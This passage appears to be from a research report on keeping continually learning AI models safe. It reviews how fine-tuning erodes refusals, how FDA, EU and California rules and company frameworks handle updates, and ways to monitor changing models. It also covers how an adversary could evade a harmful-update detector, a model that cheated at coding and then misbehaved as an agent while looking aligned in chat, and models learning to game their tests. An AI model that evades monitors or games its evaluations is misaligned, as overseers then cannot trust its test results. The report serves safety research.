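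Kim rescaled real models without changing their predictions and found that, in the median case, two of the three attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) with the largest gradients dropped out of the top three. The calculated effect of a training step on the paired grids rose by a factor of 10 to 23. Kim considers such measurements unreliable evidence of what a model has learned, because they depend on how its weights are written down. But that dependence makes them useful for predicting how the model will respond to training, which the answers don't reveal. To make this prediction, the evaluator has to use the same file and training rule that the operator will use.

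Balancing the weights before training removes part of the problem. Kim rescales each pair of grids until both have the same size, which would turn model B back into model A. When Kim did this to GPT-2 and its rescaled copy, the two training runs became identical. But the method corrects only differences of scale, and the proof allows any invertible grid G. It probably would not fix the language models that Bakman and colleagues built either, because these are not rescaled copies of safe models.

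Writing a model's weights in different coordinates can also protect safety directly. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) froze the 10% of weights most important for safety while they fine-tuned Llama 2. Rewriting the weights in coordinates chosen to concentrate the safety behaviour, before freezing them, lowered the average score for unsafe behaviour under four kinds of attack from 34.0 to 14.7.

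Checking the gradient once may still not be enough for a longer training run. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, updates that at first avoid the directions on which safety depends can move into them later in training because of the curvature of the error function. The paper proposes estimating the strength of this effect before training, monitoring it during training and checking again at the end.

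A developer with access to the weights may not need to predict the update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a region around the tested weights in which every model meets the safety requirement. If an update lands outside the region, their method moves the weights back to the nearest point inside it. For model B, such a region could let w₁ range from 9.9 to 10.1 and w₂ from 0 to 0.165. Every model in this region answers less than 5 when x = 3. The training step above would take w₂ to 0.2, the method would return it to 0.165, and the model would then answer 4.95.

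This guarantee holds for any training data, but finding the largest safe region exactly is intractable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use simple shapes, which are easier to check but may exclude many safe models. Because they check the requirement on a finite sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. They demonstrate the method on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and detecting hate speech, which are much easier to specify than everything a chatbot should refuse.

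The discussion under the LessWrong post is mostly about remedies. The author suggested that if models remain this fragile, developers could rely more on external safeguards, such as the screening classifiers that Chan mentioned. However, more capable models may learn to fool them. One reader proposed using the same fragility for protection, by building a model that loses its dangerous skills as soon as someone tries to train it for misuse. The author thought this feasible, but warned that it might also stop honest users from updating their models.

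## Laws and company rules for systems that change after approval

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues check in advance a whole region of weights that an update may reach. Some laws take a similar but less mathematical approach. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device get certain future changes approved together with the device, and the EU's AI Act contains a comparable exception. The rules for general-purpose models instead require a new assessment once a model has changed enough, and they mostly let the company decide how much is enough.

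### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software, before their makers can sell them. A maker who later changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply again. For software that improves with data, this could mean a new application for every important retraining. The FDA suggested an alternative in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and explained it in detail in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

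- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. It also states how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will be the same in every hospital.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes pass marks that the maker sets in advance.
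- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and then of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. After that, the maker can release any change on the list without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. Suitable changes include retraining on more patients of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding an input such as the patient's age. The device must keep its intended use. A significant change outside the plan, or a listed change that departs from the protocol, is likely to need a new submission. Changing the plan generally needs one too.

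The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which helps to catch gradual losses. It also recommends that makers keep their test data away from the people who develop the model, and explain how they will limit what developers learn about a test set through its repeated use. If a change fails its test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker leaves the change out of the product.

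In effect, the FDA once approves θ₀ together with an update procedure and a test that every θₜ has to pass, and the maker then runs that test on each update.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows what a plan does not cover. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. After one retraining, the false alarm and detection rates are unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A less attentive maker could have released the same model without knowing it had this ability.

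### How Fibresolve changed under its plan

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs, before they resort to a biopsy. The FDA authorised it in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under Fibresolve's change control plan. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software falls back on version 1 if these details are missing.

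Version 2 had to meet the same minimum standards as the original. It had to flag more than 30% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 80% of patients without it (specificity). The data also had to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points from version 1 in either measure.

Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. Version 1 flagged 34 of the 83 patients with IPF, and version 2 flagged 37. Of the 217 patients without IPF, version 1 cleared 188 and version 2 cleared 191. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1), so version 2 passed easily. Its six additional correct answers could be due to chance, and the team, which includes IMVARIA staff, describes the improvement as modest.

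The 10-point margin is generous enough that, on its own, it would have allowed a version that missed about four more patients than version 1 did, although that version might have failed to meet the minimum sensitivity. A fixed minimum also limits how much sensitivity the device could lose over a long series of updates.

### Do any authorised devices learn continuously?

Engineers designed version 2 of Fibresolve, trained it on the same group of patients as version 1, and tested it before release. The system did not learn from its users. This seems to be the usual pattern. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI that adapts, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, and makers generally lock them after authorisation. There appears to be no public count of how many learn continuously or how many have changed in steps, but probably very few learn continuously.

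The FDA's guidance allows for automatic updates, but it commits the agency only to considering them and suggests that makers set boundaries on what such updates can change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". In *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, an expert group on heart monitoring in clinical trials advises developers to freeze a model until its next planned version.

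China has a stricter rule. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, its regulator does not allow medical devices to learn while in use. A maker who retrains a model on new data has to apply again if the model's performance shows a statistically significant difference from that of the last registered version, whether it improves or declines. Because the comparison is always with the registered version, a series of small changes also requires a new application once they add up to a significant difference.

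The most developed legal scheme for learning systems has therefore rarely been applied to systems that learn in use. Its record so far covers planned updates a year or more apart.

### The EU's exception for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as medical devices, to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

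The same article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the first assessment must have covered the change.

The exception resembles an FDA plan but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely providers must describe the changes they expect. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, argues that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also notes that providers can choose how broad to make the first conformity assessment. For recruitment and most other uses on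 the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out that assessment itself, so it can both write and approve the list of permitted changes, whereas the FDA reviews every plan.

CERRE gives the example of an employer that regularly retrains an applicant-ranking system on the last twelve months of applications. The task and the type of data stay the same, but the system's performance may shift between demographic groups. If the provider planned for this retraining and the shift stays within the assessed limits, nobody needs to repeat the assessment. Otherwise the employer may have made a substantial modification, in which case it would take on the legal duties of a provider.

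Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to control feedback loops, by eliminating, or reducing as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future input. Suppose the employer retrains its system on the job performance of the people it hired. The system gets no information about good applicants it rejected, so a mistaken preference can reinforce itself. The article requires developers to address this risk in the design, but it sets no amount of drift at which they have to stop or reassess.

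A permitted change to one system can invalidate the testing of another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and passes the score to several others, including one that uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system has not changed, but a given score no longer means what it did when the ward system's maker tested it. The ward alarms may therefore become less reliable, even though neither maker has broken the rules.

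Providers do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that these include examples of changes that do and do not count, as the EU's guidance on medical software already does.

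### What triggers a new assessment of a general-purpose model

The exception for planned changes is hard to apply to general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. CERRE points out that systems built on them usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare a later version against. In the Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, businesses that adapt such models also complain that the Act describes a substantial modification too vaguely.

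Developers of the most capable models have separate duties under the Act, and they can show that they meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company that adheres to the Code complies with the Act. The Code's safety chapter, which appears on the web as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Three rules govern what happens later:

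- A developer has to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies through further post-training. If the developer changed the model deliberately, it has to finish a new full assessment before releasing the change.
- For its most capable models, a developer has to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It is exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.
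- A developer also has to run lighter tests, which can be automated, at points it chooses itself. It may base these on time, computing power or stages of development.

The six-month rule is stricter for models that learn than for frozen ones, because its first exemption applies only if the model has "not changed", with no allowance for immaterial changes. A model that learns every day probably can't meet that condition, though it might still qualify as similarly safe.

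It is less clear how the rule on deliberate changes applies. A company that starts each training run changes its model deliberately. If the model updates automatically, the company could argue that it made only one deliberate change, when it switched the learning on. It would then have a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report after becoming aware of a material change, while people kept using the changed model. That reading would give the most lenient deadline to the systems that are hardest to control, so a regulator would have good reason to reject it.

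The chapter treats many versions as the same model, so a developer does not need a new report for each small update. But the report must describe how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months. This plan resembles the FDA's description of modifications, but it is a forecast and does not restrict what the developer may do.

California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether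 a model has been substantially modified, and must comply with that framework.

Later fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶ operations, so a series of small updates could eventually bring a model under the law, though this would usually take a long time. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and each update uses two billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so each update adds about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. With an update every five hours, as in Composer's fastest cycle, the model would cross the threshold after almost five years.

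SB 53 also covers models that companies use internally. Subramani and colleagues think the least bounded agents may stay internal. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not clearly require a new assessment each time.

Outsiders and developers can disagree about compliance even for a new model. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. GPT-5.3-Codex had a name and a release date, but someone who wanted to challenge an unannounced update would first have to discover that it had happened.

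### The companies' own triggers

Because the Code and SB 53 leave so much to developers, the wording of company frameworks matters. Anthropic has called for transparency rules that would have developers update their published reports when they substantially modify a model, but someone would still have to define what counts as a substantial modification.

Earlier company frameworks set numerical triggers for new evaluations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both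 companies have since revised these documents, so the numbers illustrate how such triggers work but are not a guide to current obligations.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied more on judgement. It covered incremental updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. A series of small, expected gains can add up to a large one without any update meeting that description. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address specific legal obligations, and says it covers subjects including model reporting and updates to the framework.

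### A model that improves slightly every day

Suppose a large company updates its best general-purpose model every day, using data from its users. At the last full assessment, the model completed 20% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill. Each update adds 0.1 percentage points to that score, and the company considers a rise of 10 points significant. The score reaches 30% on day 100 and about 38% after six months.

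| Trigger | When it would fire |
|---|---|
| EU Code: material change | Day 100, if the company compares the model with the last assessed version and runs the test that day |
| EU Code: six-monthly report | By about day 182, unless an exemption applies |
| SB 53: substantially modified version | Day 100 or never, depending on the company's definition |
| SB 53: summary on internal use | Every three months by default, possibly without new tests |
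| Anthropic, 2024: six months of fine-tuning | About day 182 |
| Anthropic, 2024: fourfold effective compute | Probably not for years |
| OpenAI, 2025: unexpectedly large gain | Possibly never |

Whether a model has changed enough to trigger a rule based on significant change depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Compared with the previous day's model, the improvement is always 0.1 points, which no company would call substantial. The Code handles this fairly well, because the developer has to ask whether the case in its last report still holds. SB 53 refers to a modified version of an "existing" model, which could mean the last assessed version or yesterday's. Developers could resolve this ambiguity by specifying in their frameworks which version they compare against.

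Time-based triggers do not depend on anyone noticing a change, but they can fire late. In the example, people would use a model above the company's limit for 82 days before the six-month report was due. If the company updated its model every five hours instead of daily, it could go through about 870 versions between reports. A sudden failure, like that of Shao and colleagues' customer service agent, would also go unreported until the next due date unless the company's monitoring caught it.

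The daily updates would also cause difficulties for other companies. A firm that turns the model into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. According to CERRE, whether a newer underlying model counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it. The firm would find it hard to describe in advance what another company's model will learn from its users, so it would probably have to insist on a frozen version.

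### Could a change plan work for a general-purpose model?

Change plans let improvements reach people sooner. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without them, regulatory bottlenecks could delay better software for patients. Leaving a device unchanged also has risks, because its performance can decline as hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. A change plan also commits the maker to pass marks before it knows how an update will score, so the maker can't quietly lower them to approve a disappointing version.

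But Fibresolve suits this approach unusually well. It answers one question, doctors can establish the correct answer, and two error rates describe most of what matters about its performance. A general-purpose model has many uses, and nobody has agreed on a list of changes it may undergo. The FDA recommends limiting planned changes to a small number of specific ones, each with its own test, and a change described as "learns from its users" is far too broad to qualify.

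A narrower entry, such as "retrains on ordinary questions and answers", would limit the training data but not its effects on the model. Guo and colleagues found that harmless examples of this kind weakened Llama 3.1's refusals while barely lowering its general-knowledge score. A plan that tracked only knowledge might have allowed such an update.

New abilities are also harder to handle. The maker of the hospital monitor has to apply again if it wants to advertise one unplanned ability. Developers train general-purpose models to improve at a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody has listed, so the same rule would require these developers to apply constantly.

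A plan for a general-purpose model could instead list outcomes that no update may produce. For example, a developer could promise to withhold any version that fulfils more than 1% of malware requests, or that scores 10 points higher on a hacking test than the last assessed version. Developers could state these limits where the Code already requires them to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model would fail. The plan would protect only against harms that the developer had foreseen and could measure. It would also lack the outside check in the FDA's scheme, because neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a regulator to approve a developer's limits before the model starts to change.

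## Ways to test a model that keeps changing

A developer who promises to withhold any version that fulfils more than 1% of malware requests must measure that rate on every version, quickly enough to keep up with updates. In 2026, researchers tried several of the proposed tests and safeguards on real models.

### Re-testing every version

The simplest method is to repeat the same tests after every update. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) recommends testing throughout learning when safety is critical, despite the extra computing time, because harmful changes can go unnoticed between widely spaced tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this would be ideal but consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately for each user. Repeated testing is practical for one shared model with automated tests, but small losses in performance can still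 be hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

As an illustration, suppose a newly released model gives unsafe answers to 1% of harmful requests, and each update adds 0.05 percentage points. The developer tests every version on 2,000 prompts. If p is the rate of unsafe answers and n the number of prompts, the standard error of the difference between two similar versions is about

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

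which is 0.31 points here, six times the change from one update. The table shows the average difference the developer would see, in standard errors.

| Updates since release | Unsafe answers | Compared with previous version | Compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 34 | 2.7% | 0.1 | 4.0 |

Thirty-four updates take about a week at Composer's fastest pace. By then the rate has almost tripled, and no comparison with the previous version is likely to have revealed the increase. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the original, which requires only the original's stored results. Comparisons with the previous version are still useful for catching sudden failures.

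More prompts would help, but detecting a single step of 0.05 points would take about 620,000 prompts per version. This estimate uses the rule in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), which defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, a drift that a test at the usual 5% level detects 80% of the time.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 34 tests a week give about 1.7 false alarms even if the model never changes. Dividing the 5% among the 34 tests raises the threshold to about 3.2 standard errors. In the example, the comparison with the original would typically cross that threshold around the 26th update, after five or six days.

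Checking a test repeatedly as results come in causes a similar problem. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated updates that changed exactly 2% of a model's answers, the most their test allowed. When they recalculated an ordinary test with a nominal error rate of 5% after every five answers, it wrongly passed 33% of these updates. A test designed for continuous checking passed 3.3%.

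*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh set. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Developers can calculate this share without judging which outcome was right. But it doesn't capture differences between two answers to the same request, so developers also have to score the content of the answers.

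Kaplan checks the test by sampling the same model twice, which should show no difference. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest drift the method could detect was about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points, so a developer who reports "no change" on such a small set could have missed a substantial loss of refusals. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

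### Trial updates before release

A developer can also run the update procedure on a copy of the model before release and test the result. Bakman and colleagues proved that no number of questions to the unchanged model can reveal certain differences, but testing the updated copy can reveal them.

Usama and Qadir measured how well a partial trial run of an update predicts the effects of the full update. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for narrow purposes, such as answering medical questions, and recorded which of the models' answers changed on multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. They then tried to predict which answers outside the intended subject would change. Predictions based on the update's stated purpose or its training data were little better than guessing. Predictions based on a trial run with a quarter of the training steps were much better. In seven of eight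 cases, they correctly distinguished a question whose answer changed from one whose answer did not 85% to 96% of the time.

However, the trial differed from the real update only in its length and random seed. A developer whose model will learn from next month's users does not have next month's data. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose simulating it in sandboxes, where a system learns over many sessions from scripted inputs, from simulated users who react to what it does, or from tasks it chooses itself. The evaluator pauses learning at regular intervals to measure the system's abilities and behaviour. The records can then be used to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system will change, given its current state and its next inputs.

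Running months of simulated use is expensive, and the results may not carry over to real use. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw two warnings from the mathematics of dynamical systems. The first is that the system may be chaotic, so that small differences grow. If the gap between a sandbox copy and the deployed model grew by 10% with each update, it would be about 25 times as large after 34 updates. The second is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into one that never appeared in the sandbox. No number of good runs can rule out a danger, although a single bad run is enough to prove that it exists. An attacker can also look for the rare inputs that lead to it.

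Nobody yet knows how common these problems are in language models. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend testing current systems to find out, and designing update rules under which small differences shrink. If each update halved a difference, less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten updates.

### Limits on distance from the tested version

In the post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its tested version, and automatically re-evaluating it if it drifts too far. The regulator or developer would have to decide what kind of distance to measure.

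The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide to behaviour. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares a harmless fine-tune with two random updates of the same size. The fine-tune added 14.1 points to the share of Korean answers that an automatic safety model classified as unsafe, while the random updates had no detectable effect. Even a quarter of the fine-tune's update raised the share by 4.0 points on average over three runs, with no detectable fall in the score on the model's own task.

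Keeping every weight within tight limits does not guarantee a working model. Liu and colleagues took an update whose training had gone badly wrong and moved each weight to the nearest value within their limits. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about two million, compared with below 30 for the released model.

Usama and Qadir measure changes in behaviour instead. Before training, the developer declares a region E of inputs where the update is supposed to change the model's decisions, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can alter it later. The leakage is the share of decisions that change outside that region:

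λ(E) = P(d₀(x) ≠ d₁(x), given that x is outside E)

where d₀(x) and d₁(x) are the old and new models' decisions on input x. This suits legal change plans, which also depend on changes declared in advance. Measuring leakage requires no correct answers, so the developer can use ordinary traffic. If the true leakage were 2%, the chance of seeing no change in 149 questions would be 5%, so about 150 unchanged answers are the least that could support a 2% limit at that level of confidence.

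Fine-tuning Qwen on medicine changed 9.9% of its answers outside medicine, and only a third of all the changed answers were about medicine. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points even though 7.7% of the answers there switched between right and wrong, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed a problem. Without extra protection, none of the LoRA updates for medicine, law or a new company policy met a 5% limit. Usama and Qadir then added a training penalty for departing from the old model's answers on unlabelled questions, a method related to replay. The strongest penalty cut the medical update's changes outside medicine to 1.4% of answers. With the penalty, all six updates across the two models met the 5% limit after 200 to 1,750 questions, though Qwen lost part of its small gain in medicine.

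The penalty's benefit lasted over four updates. After four ordinary updates, 19% of Qwen's decisions and 41% of Llama's differed from the original model's outside all the declared regions, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% with the penalty. Adding up the guarantees for the four updates gave upper limits of 12.0% and 17.6%, while comparing the final model directly with the original gave tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. At 5% per update, the sum reaches 100%, and so guarantees nothing, after 20 updates, or about four days at Composer's fastest pace.

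A low average can also hide a large change in one area. One update meant to edit particular facts had leakage of only 5.3% on Qwen and 7.3% on Llama, but it rewrote about 90% of the answers about neighbouring facts. A developer who cares about refusals therefore has to measure them separately. A model can also become worse inside the declared region while staying within its limit, because this method does not check whether the intended changes were good.

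The method does not yet work for open-ended conversation. Even with the weights unchanged, changing how many requests were processed at once altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's, because tiny rounding differences grow over a long answer. This variation alone exceeds 10%, so no update could meet a 5% or even a 10% limit. The method is therefore more promising for decisions such as whether to refuse than for the content of a long answer.

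### A detector for harmful updates

In May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues proposed a detector for companies that offer test-time training to customers. If training makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, it should also make harmful answers more probable. The detector checks for this without looking at the customer's data:

1. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening words of an answer that complies.
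2. It measures the perplexity of each opening before and after the update. A lower perplexity means that the model finds the text more probable.
3. It averages the falls in perplexity and divides by their standard deviation.
4. If the result exceeds a threshold set for that model, the provider flags the request.

If perplexity fell by 8 on average with a standard deviation of 10, the score would be 0.8. That is above the threshold of 0.56 for Llama 3 8B but below the 0.91 for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

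Antonelli and colleagues tried the detector on four models with up to eight billion weights. The malicious requests trained the model on five harmful examples, while the harmless ones used everyday instructions or mathematics. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the requests and tested the detector on the rest. It caught every malicious request and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. The test used about 50 requests of each kind per model, so 2% is one false alarm, and the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. If only one request in 1,000 were malicious, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms for every real attack.

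The full procedure also tracks 100 harmless mathematics questions, so the provider must run the model on 200 short texts before and after the update. This takes negligible compute compared with a large training run, but may take more than an update of a few gradient steps made for a single answer.

Antonelli and colleagues expect informed adversaries to evade the detector. An adversary who guessed the private questions could train the model to keep its perplexity on them unchanged, and training on similar public questions might also work. Their own "private" set came from a public benchmark, so a provider would have to write a new one. They also did not test whether their method can detect the gradual loss of refusals from harmless training. An operator who keeps its updates could test this by comparing perplexity with that of the original model, so that small shifts add up.

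### Update logs and rollback

Barez also proposes detailed logs of what a model learned in use. These would help an investigator find the cause of a known fault, but they would not measure the model's behaviour. They would also create a lasting record of users' data, which customers such as law firms might not accept.

Rollback is useful even if nobody finds the cause. Liu and colleagues keep each update in a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model. In two runs of six updates on a model with eight billion weights, rounding returned all 6.9 billion constrained weights to their released values. However, the space for such updates is limited. In one set of experiments with a smaller model, they estimated that all the updates together, including the first, could add only about 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first task added. Once the space runs out, the operator has to issue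 a new release, which lowered average benchmark accuracy by about 0.8 points.

Removing one bad update from the middle of a series is harder, because each later update started from weights that included it. In the memory module with a single number, the first reading of a token raised W from 0 to 1, and the second raised it to 1.5. Subtracting the first change leaves 0.5, but a module that had read the token only once would hold 1. To remove an update properly, the operator has to return to the version before it and repeat all the later training.

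Rollback also cannot undo harm already done, so its value depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system's behaviour. These would act sooner, but they would need forecasting monitors, which nobody has yet built for such systems.

### Keeping safety-relevant parts fixed

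Much of the re-testing might be unnecessary if learning could not change the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour. Barez suggests separating stable components from those that learn. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan asks whether networks could have a core module for fundamental values that stays the same while more peripheral beliefs change.

Freezing weights does not by itself freeze the behaviour they support, as Llama 3.1's loss of refusals under LoRA showed.

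Developers can separate old and new behaviour more cleanly by keeping two models and sending the updated one only requests about the update's subject. Usama and Qadir considered using another model as a router to identify those requests. The tested model handles everything else, so its behaviour there cannot change. But the router recognised only 63% to 77% of the relevant requests, which would have lost 10% to 25% of the intended improvement. This approach would suit a hospital that wants better medical answers, but not an assistant that is supposed to improve at everything.

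Filters outside the model are also easy to keep unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect them to remain useful against clearly harmful outputs such as toxic language, but warn that they may miss new abilities. A monitor tuned on the released version may also flag tasks the model has since learned to do correctly.

### Checking internal mechanisms

Barez compares current evaluation to a driving test for a car that modifies itself afterwards, and suggests checking a model's internal features after every update, as one would check that the car's brakes are still connected. If researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could check those instead of trying thousands of prompts, and they might detect damage before it affected the model's answers. Barez acknowledges that the tools for tracking such features as a model learns do not yet exist.

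Kaplan's experiments offer some support for the idea of early warning. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then tested whether the model declined to seek more resources or influence than it needed. When the model could reason before answering, training with 75% harmful answers lowered its score by only 1.2 points compared with training on correct answers, a difference too small to detect. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower.

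Measurements of the model's internal activity had already shown the change. For each of seven traits, Kaplan used a direction in the network's internal state that separates responses with the trait from those without it, and measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved along it. These measurements shifted steadily as the share of harmful training data grew, even though the answers stayed the same with reasoning on. An operator who tested only with reasoning on would have passed a model that behaved much worse once someone turned reasoning off to save money.

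The readings came from two small models given deliberately harmful training, so they may be less clear after ordinary updates. Taking them also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models usually lack. A shift in the readings does not show how much harm users will encounter, so it is a better reason to run more behavioural tests than to withdraw a model automatically.

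### Safety training between updates

Developers could also repair a model between updates, for example with the daily character training suggested in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*. As an alternative to rerunning the whole alignment process, the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes training that rewards matching current preferences and penalises departures from earlier aligned versions. It also notes that ideas of desirable behaviour change over time. If a developer deliberately relaxes a rule, a comparison with the original model will flag the change as drift, so someone has to update the reference answers too.

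*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a test of this kind of repair. Further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry education raised the success rate of attempts to bypass several models' safeguards from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original training kept the rate at about 2%. These examples amounted to 5% of the chemistry data, so the method adds little enough training to be practical for every update.

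The main risk is that the training and the test use the same kinds of tasks. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Developers who repair a model with chat examples therefore need to test it on other kinds of work.

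### Models that learn from their tests

Chan and Barez both warn that a model that learns in use may also learn from tests. For example, if evaluators always phrase requests for malware formally and reward refusals, the model might learn to refuse only formal requests.

Evaluators can switch learning off during tests, as Pacchiardi and colleagues do in their proposed sandboxes. This has little downside if the company retrains the model on its own schedule, because evaluators can test a saved checkpoint and keep their conversations out of the training data. But if the model adapts before every answer, switching learning off would hide any loss of refusals that the adaptation causes, such as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. It would also hide how the model changes during a long attempt to persuade it.

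Evaluators can avoid much of this loss by testing a disposable copy with learning left on. They delete the copy after the test, so nothing it learned reaches the version people use. Each test needs a fresh copy, and outside evaluators would need the provider's help to make one.

Even then, the developer can fit the model to the test by choosing which versions to release. Suppose the developer accepts at most 30 unsafe answers in 2,000. A version whose true rate is 2%, or 40 in 2,000, has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the developer retrains and tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is nearly half. Usama and Qadir's guarantee for a series of updates therefore requires fresh test data whenever earlier results influenced which version the developer released, unless the developer applies a much stricter standard.

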